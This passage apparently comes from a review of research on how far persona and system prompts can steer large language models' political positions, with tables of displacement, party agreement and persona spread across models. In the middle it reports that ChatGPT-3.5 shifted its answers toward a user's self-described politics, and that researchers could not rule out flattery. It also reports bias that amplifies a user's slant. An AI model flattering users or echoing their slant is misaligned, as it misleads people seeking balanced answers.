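Suppose two models always differ by 10 points, and a study uses two prompts. If switching prompts shifts both models by 20 points, model identity accounts for 20% of the variance. If it shifts them by 80 points, model identity accounts for 1.5%. Bućan and colleagues cite a 2026 audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the questionnaire's wording instead. Model identity accounted for more than 90% of the variance in that audit.

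Distances in points are easier to interpret. The first column of numbers below shows how far, on average, the twelve ideological prompts moved each model from its default, measured on the economic and society axes together.

| Model | Average displacement | Area, economic and government axes | Area, economic and society axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 33.3 | 30.9% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.6 Max Preview | 33.3 | 38.7% | 32.5% |
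| GPT-5 | 31.4 | 33.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.2 | 15.3% | 11.3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 28.8 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 26.5 | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 24.0 | 14.5% | 10.6% |

The differences in displacement between neighbouring models are too small to support a strict ranking. The area columns come from two smaller experiments that used four prompts, each specifying a position on two axes at once. Bućan and colleagues joined a model's four average positions into a four-sided figure and calculated its area as a percentage of the whole square. Other prompts might extend that area. It isn't comparable with the coverage figures from the PersonaHub experiments, which are based on counts of occupied cells.

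Claude and Grok had nearly the same average displacement, but Grok's area was more than twice as large on both pairs of axes, a difference that a single steerability score would not show. Claude moved a fair distance when a prompt named one direction but stayed much closer to its default when a prompt combined two.

Bućan and colleagues couldn't test the effect of size because the developers of most of these models don't disclose it. The two models with published weights, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek v3.1, are both far larger than the 70B-class open models, yet Kimi K2 had the highest average displacement and DeepSeek v3.1 the lowest. This suggests that if size still widens the range of opinions among models this large, other differences can outweigh it.

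Prompt length doesn't explain the shifts, at least in DeepSeek. A 228-word neutral persona moved it 3.9 points from its default, while the four hardline prompts moved it an average of 37.8 points.

### Distance moved and distance remaining

As in the label experiments on open models, an off-centre default leaves a model more room to move in one direction than in the other. If a model's default economic score is 70, where 100 is fully left-wing and 0 fully right-wing, it can move up to 70 points right but only 30 points left. It can therefore move further when steered right and still end up closer to the target when steered left.

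| Prompt | Steered score | Distance moved | Distance remaining | Share of the available room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 92 | 22 | 8 | 73% |
| Right-wing | 12 | 58 | 12 | 83% |

The right-wing prompt moves the model much further, but the left-wing prompt brings it closer to its target. This happens when the model starts further from one target and also ends further from it, but the remaining distances differ by less than the starting distances, whose difference is twice the default's distance from the centre. Here the remaining distances differ by 4 points and the starting distances by 40.

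The next table gives the results for the hardline prompts, averaged over the seven models. Distance moved is measured across both axes, while distance remaining is measured only on the axis the prompt targeted.

| Hardline prompt | Distance moved | Distance remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

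The economic results show the same reversal. By default, six of the seven models were on the economic left, and all seven were on the progressive side of the society axis. Bućan and colleagues conclude that the asymmetry comes from these starting points and doesn't mean that models comply more readily with right-wing or authoritarian prompts.

That explanation fits the economic results better than the social ones. The authoritarian prompt moved the models further than the libertarian prompt did and brought them closer to its target. The society axis is an imperfect test, because a libertarian doesn't have to be a progressive, but the pattern also appears on the government axis, which runs from 0 (authority) to 100 (liberty). The average default score there was about 56. The authoritarian prompt lowered it to about 6, which is 89% of the possible distance, and the libertarian prompt raised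 it to about 85, which is 67%.

An off-centre default doesn't explain that difference. The models may respond more strongly to authoritarian prompts, or the authoritarian prompt may be more forceful. It describes order as sacred and human nature as dangerous, and Bućan and colleagues tested only one wording at each intensity.

Bernardelle and colleagues found a similar asymmetry in GPT-5.1. The model answered the Political Compass Test with its reasoning mode off as each of 100 personas, first without political labels and then with them. The personas alone varied its positions somewhat. Both labels moved the answers in the intended direction, and the right-authoritarian label moved them visibly further. The researchers compared the results only by eye and describe the test as exploratory, so it supports few conclusions about other commercial models.

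*GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2024) also separates how far a model's answers move from how close they are to a real party's. It uses 418 statements from the Wahl-o-Mat, an official German quiz that compares voters' answers with those of the parties. A model scores 1 for giving the same answer as a party, 0 for the opposite answer, and 0.5 if only one of the two is neutral. When given no persona, all six commercial models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, agreed most with the Greens or the Social Democrats and least with the right-wing AfD.

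Their 2024 paper gives steering results only for ChatGPT-3.5. The table shows the model's agreement with each party before and after it was told in the prompt that it was that party's parliamentary leader.

| Party | No persona | Party leader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 63.5% | 70.0% | +6.5 |
| SPD (Social Democrats) | 61.6% | 66.7% | +5.1 |
| The Left | 58.8% | 65.4% | +6.6 |
| CDU-CSU (conservatives) | 54.7% | 67.8% | +13.1 |
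| FDP (economic liberals) | 53.3% | 61.0% | +7.7 |
| AfD (right-wing) | 43.3% | 55.9% | +12.7 |

The AfD persona moved the model's answers nearly twice as far towards the AfD as the Greens persona moved them towards the Greens, but left them much further from full agreement with the party. Answering as the AfD's leader, the model agreed more with the CDU-CSU and the FDP, at about 64% each, than with the AfD. Its answers were typical of the political right in general, perhaps because it had too little information about the AfD's own positions.

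The scoring makes failures hard to identify. Batzner and colleagues recorded refusals as neutral answers, which earn half a point whether a party agrees or disagrees. A model that refused every question would therefore score close to 50% with most parties, not far below ChatGPT-3.5's score as the AfD leader.

Batzner and colleagues also tried prompts in which the user claimed to be the politician. ChatGPT-3.5 shifted about as much as when it played the role itself, and its agreement with the Greens rose further, to 73.0%. So a user's self-description can steer a model even when the user doesn't ask it to take on a viewpoint. They call this personalization because they can't tell from their test whether the model is flattering the user.

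### Hardline prompts and unusual combinations

Stronger prompts didn't always have stronger effects. In five of the seven models Bućan and colleagues tested, the hardline left-wing prompt produced a less left-wing economic score than the intermediate version. Three of those models (GPT-5, Grok and Gemini) also moved less overall. The other two, Kimi and Qwen, moved further on the society axis while their economic scores moved back.

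Hedging doesn't explain this, because the models chose the neutral option for only 2% of statements under the hardline left-wing prompt, compared with 38% by default. Bućan and colleagues suggest that safety training may limit extreme answers, but they also say there may be problems with the prompts or the questionnaire. For example, a revolutionary who wants to abolish private companies might reject a proposal to regulate them, and the questionnaire could count that answer as right-wing.

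When prompts combined economic and social views, all seven models also came closer to the requested position for the familiar pairings of left-wing economics with progressive values and right-wing economics with traditional values. Their average distance from the target was 6 to 13 points greater for the opposite pairings. When the government axis replaced the society axis, six of the seven models showed a similar difference, and Grok showed almost none.

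When the prompts specified only economic and government positions, they still affected society scores, which varied by 32 to 62 points within each model. The authoritarian-right prompt moved every model to the traditional side. The models in Liu, Diab and Fried's study had similar trouble with incongruous personas. However, some of the quiz's statements count towards more than one axis, so certain combinations of scores may be impossible to reach. Bućan and colleagues can't tell how much of the pattern comes from the quiz rather than the models.

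The models also changed their answers to the same statements. Under the hardline prompts, the average rank correlation between two models' shifts on each statement ranged from 0.66 for the libertarian prompt to 0.81 for the economic-right one. With the authoritarian prompt, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three-quarters of the statements. This agreement could come from similar training data, similar post-training or an accurate reading of the same prompt.

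### Refusals and forced answers

The models rarely refused. After one retry, only ten of the 63,700 answers were still missing, six of them because of refusals. But the instructions required the model to choose an answer, which may have discouraged refusals, so Bućan and colleagues ran another test that explicitly allowed refusals. DeepSeek refused in five of 420 answers (1.19%). This result doesn't show how often the other six models would have refused.

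In the combined-prompt experiments, Claude refused to answer seven of 700 questions when it had no persona and none when it had one. A model that refuses to state a default opinion may therefore still express one when given a persona.

Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that forced choices may also exaggerate how steerable the models are, because a small change in a model's leaning can appear as a switch from one side to the other. The results don't show whether GPT-5 would defend the same positions at length.

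The system prompts are another reason for caution, because companies that build products on these models can write them but ordinary users often can't. Bućan and colleagues note that a product could also generate a similar prompt from a user's history, without anyone deliberately choosing the political viewpoint it contains.

### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2

Even without known sizes or base versions, researchers can compare successive models from one company. In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave the Political Compass Test to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, along with two models from other companies. Each model answered with a neutral persona and as a supporter of each of five Argentine political traditions, including Peronism and the libertarian movement of President Javier Milei. The study was about the effect of language, but it also reports the variance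 in scores between personas. The table gives the economic-axis variances as standard deviations.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.4 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Mistral Large | 5.9 | 6.9 |

In both languages, the personas were much further apart in GPT-4o than in GPT-3.5, but closer together in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o. Newer OpenAI models therefore don't necessarily have a wider range. GPT-5.2's personas were also closer together than those of Qwen2.5-72B, an open model that Alibaba released earlier. Refusals and invalid answers can't explain the difference, since they made up at most 0.4% of any model's answers in either language.

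GPT-5.2's narrower spread may reflect greater accuracy rather than a loss of ability, since GPT-4o may have exaggerated the differences between Argentine parties. Levy Yeyati and colleagues didn't compare the answers with those of Argentine voters, so their data can't show which explanation is correct. On the social axis, the standard deviation was at most 1.6 for every model, perhaps only because these personas differ mainly in their economic views.

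GPT-3.5 had the narrowest economic range here, but in tests by Liu, Diab and Fried it consistently wrote statements on the requested side for typical political personas. Their prompts named the stance, whereas a model given the name of an Argentine movement has to work out what the movement's supporters believe about each statement.

### Defaults and range in developers' policies

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) commits the company to keeping ChatGPT "objective by default, with the user in control". This aim comes from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Under such a policy, a narrow default is intentional, but users should still be able to get other viewpoints.

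OpenAI tested how its models handle political questions with different amounts of slant. In a summary reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory, the company reports that its models stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. It also reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models.

According to the trade publication MediaPost, the bias usually took one of three forms: presenting a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, or using language that amplified the user's slant. Political refusals were rare. Counting amplification as bias limits user control. A model may write a one-sided speech when someone asks for it, but it shouldn't become more partisan just because a question is worded angrily. The prompts in which a user claims to be a politician fall between these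 cases, since the user reveals a viewpoint without asking the model to express one.

Anthropic's evaluation compares responses to paired requests from opposing political sides. This tests whether the model treats both sides equally, but it doesn't measure the range of opinions the model can be steered to express. A model that wrote equally weak essays for both sides could be even-handed and still be hard to steer in either direction.

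Judging even-handedness is also difficult. When Anthropic used GPT-5 to check Claude's grading on 250 prompts, the two graders differed most on Meta's Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of responses as even-handed although one of them only looked helpful and didn't do what the user had asked. In a study of the range of opinions a model can be steered to express, such a response is a failure to express the requested view.

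Developers and their customers can also change a model's defaults without retraining it. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research by political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, who found that users overwhelmingly perceived some of the most popular models as left-leaning. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers more neutral, and more users trusted those answers.

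Bućan and colleagues argue that a limited range is a more serious problem than the default, because whoever writes the system prompt can change the default, but getting a model to express a position that no prompt can elicit requires changing the model itself. Their data suggest that a model can be noncommittal by default and still have a wide range. Qwen3.6 chose the neutral option for 82% of statements by default and had one of the widest ranges, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite chose it for 6% and had one of the narrowest. Qwen's range may be wide partly because it starts near the centre, with room to move in every direction.
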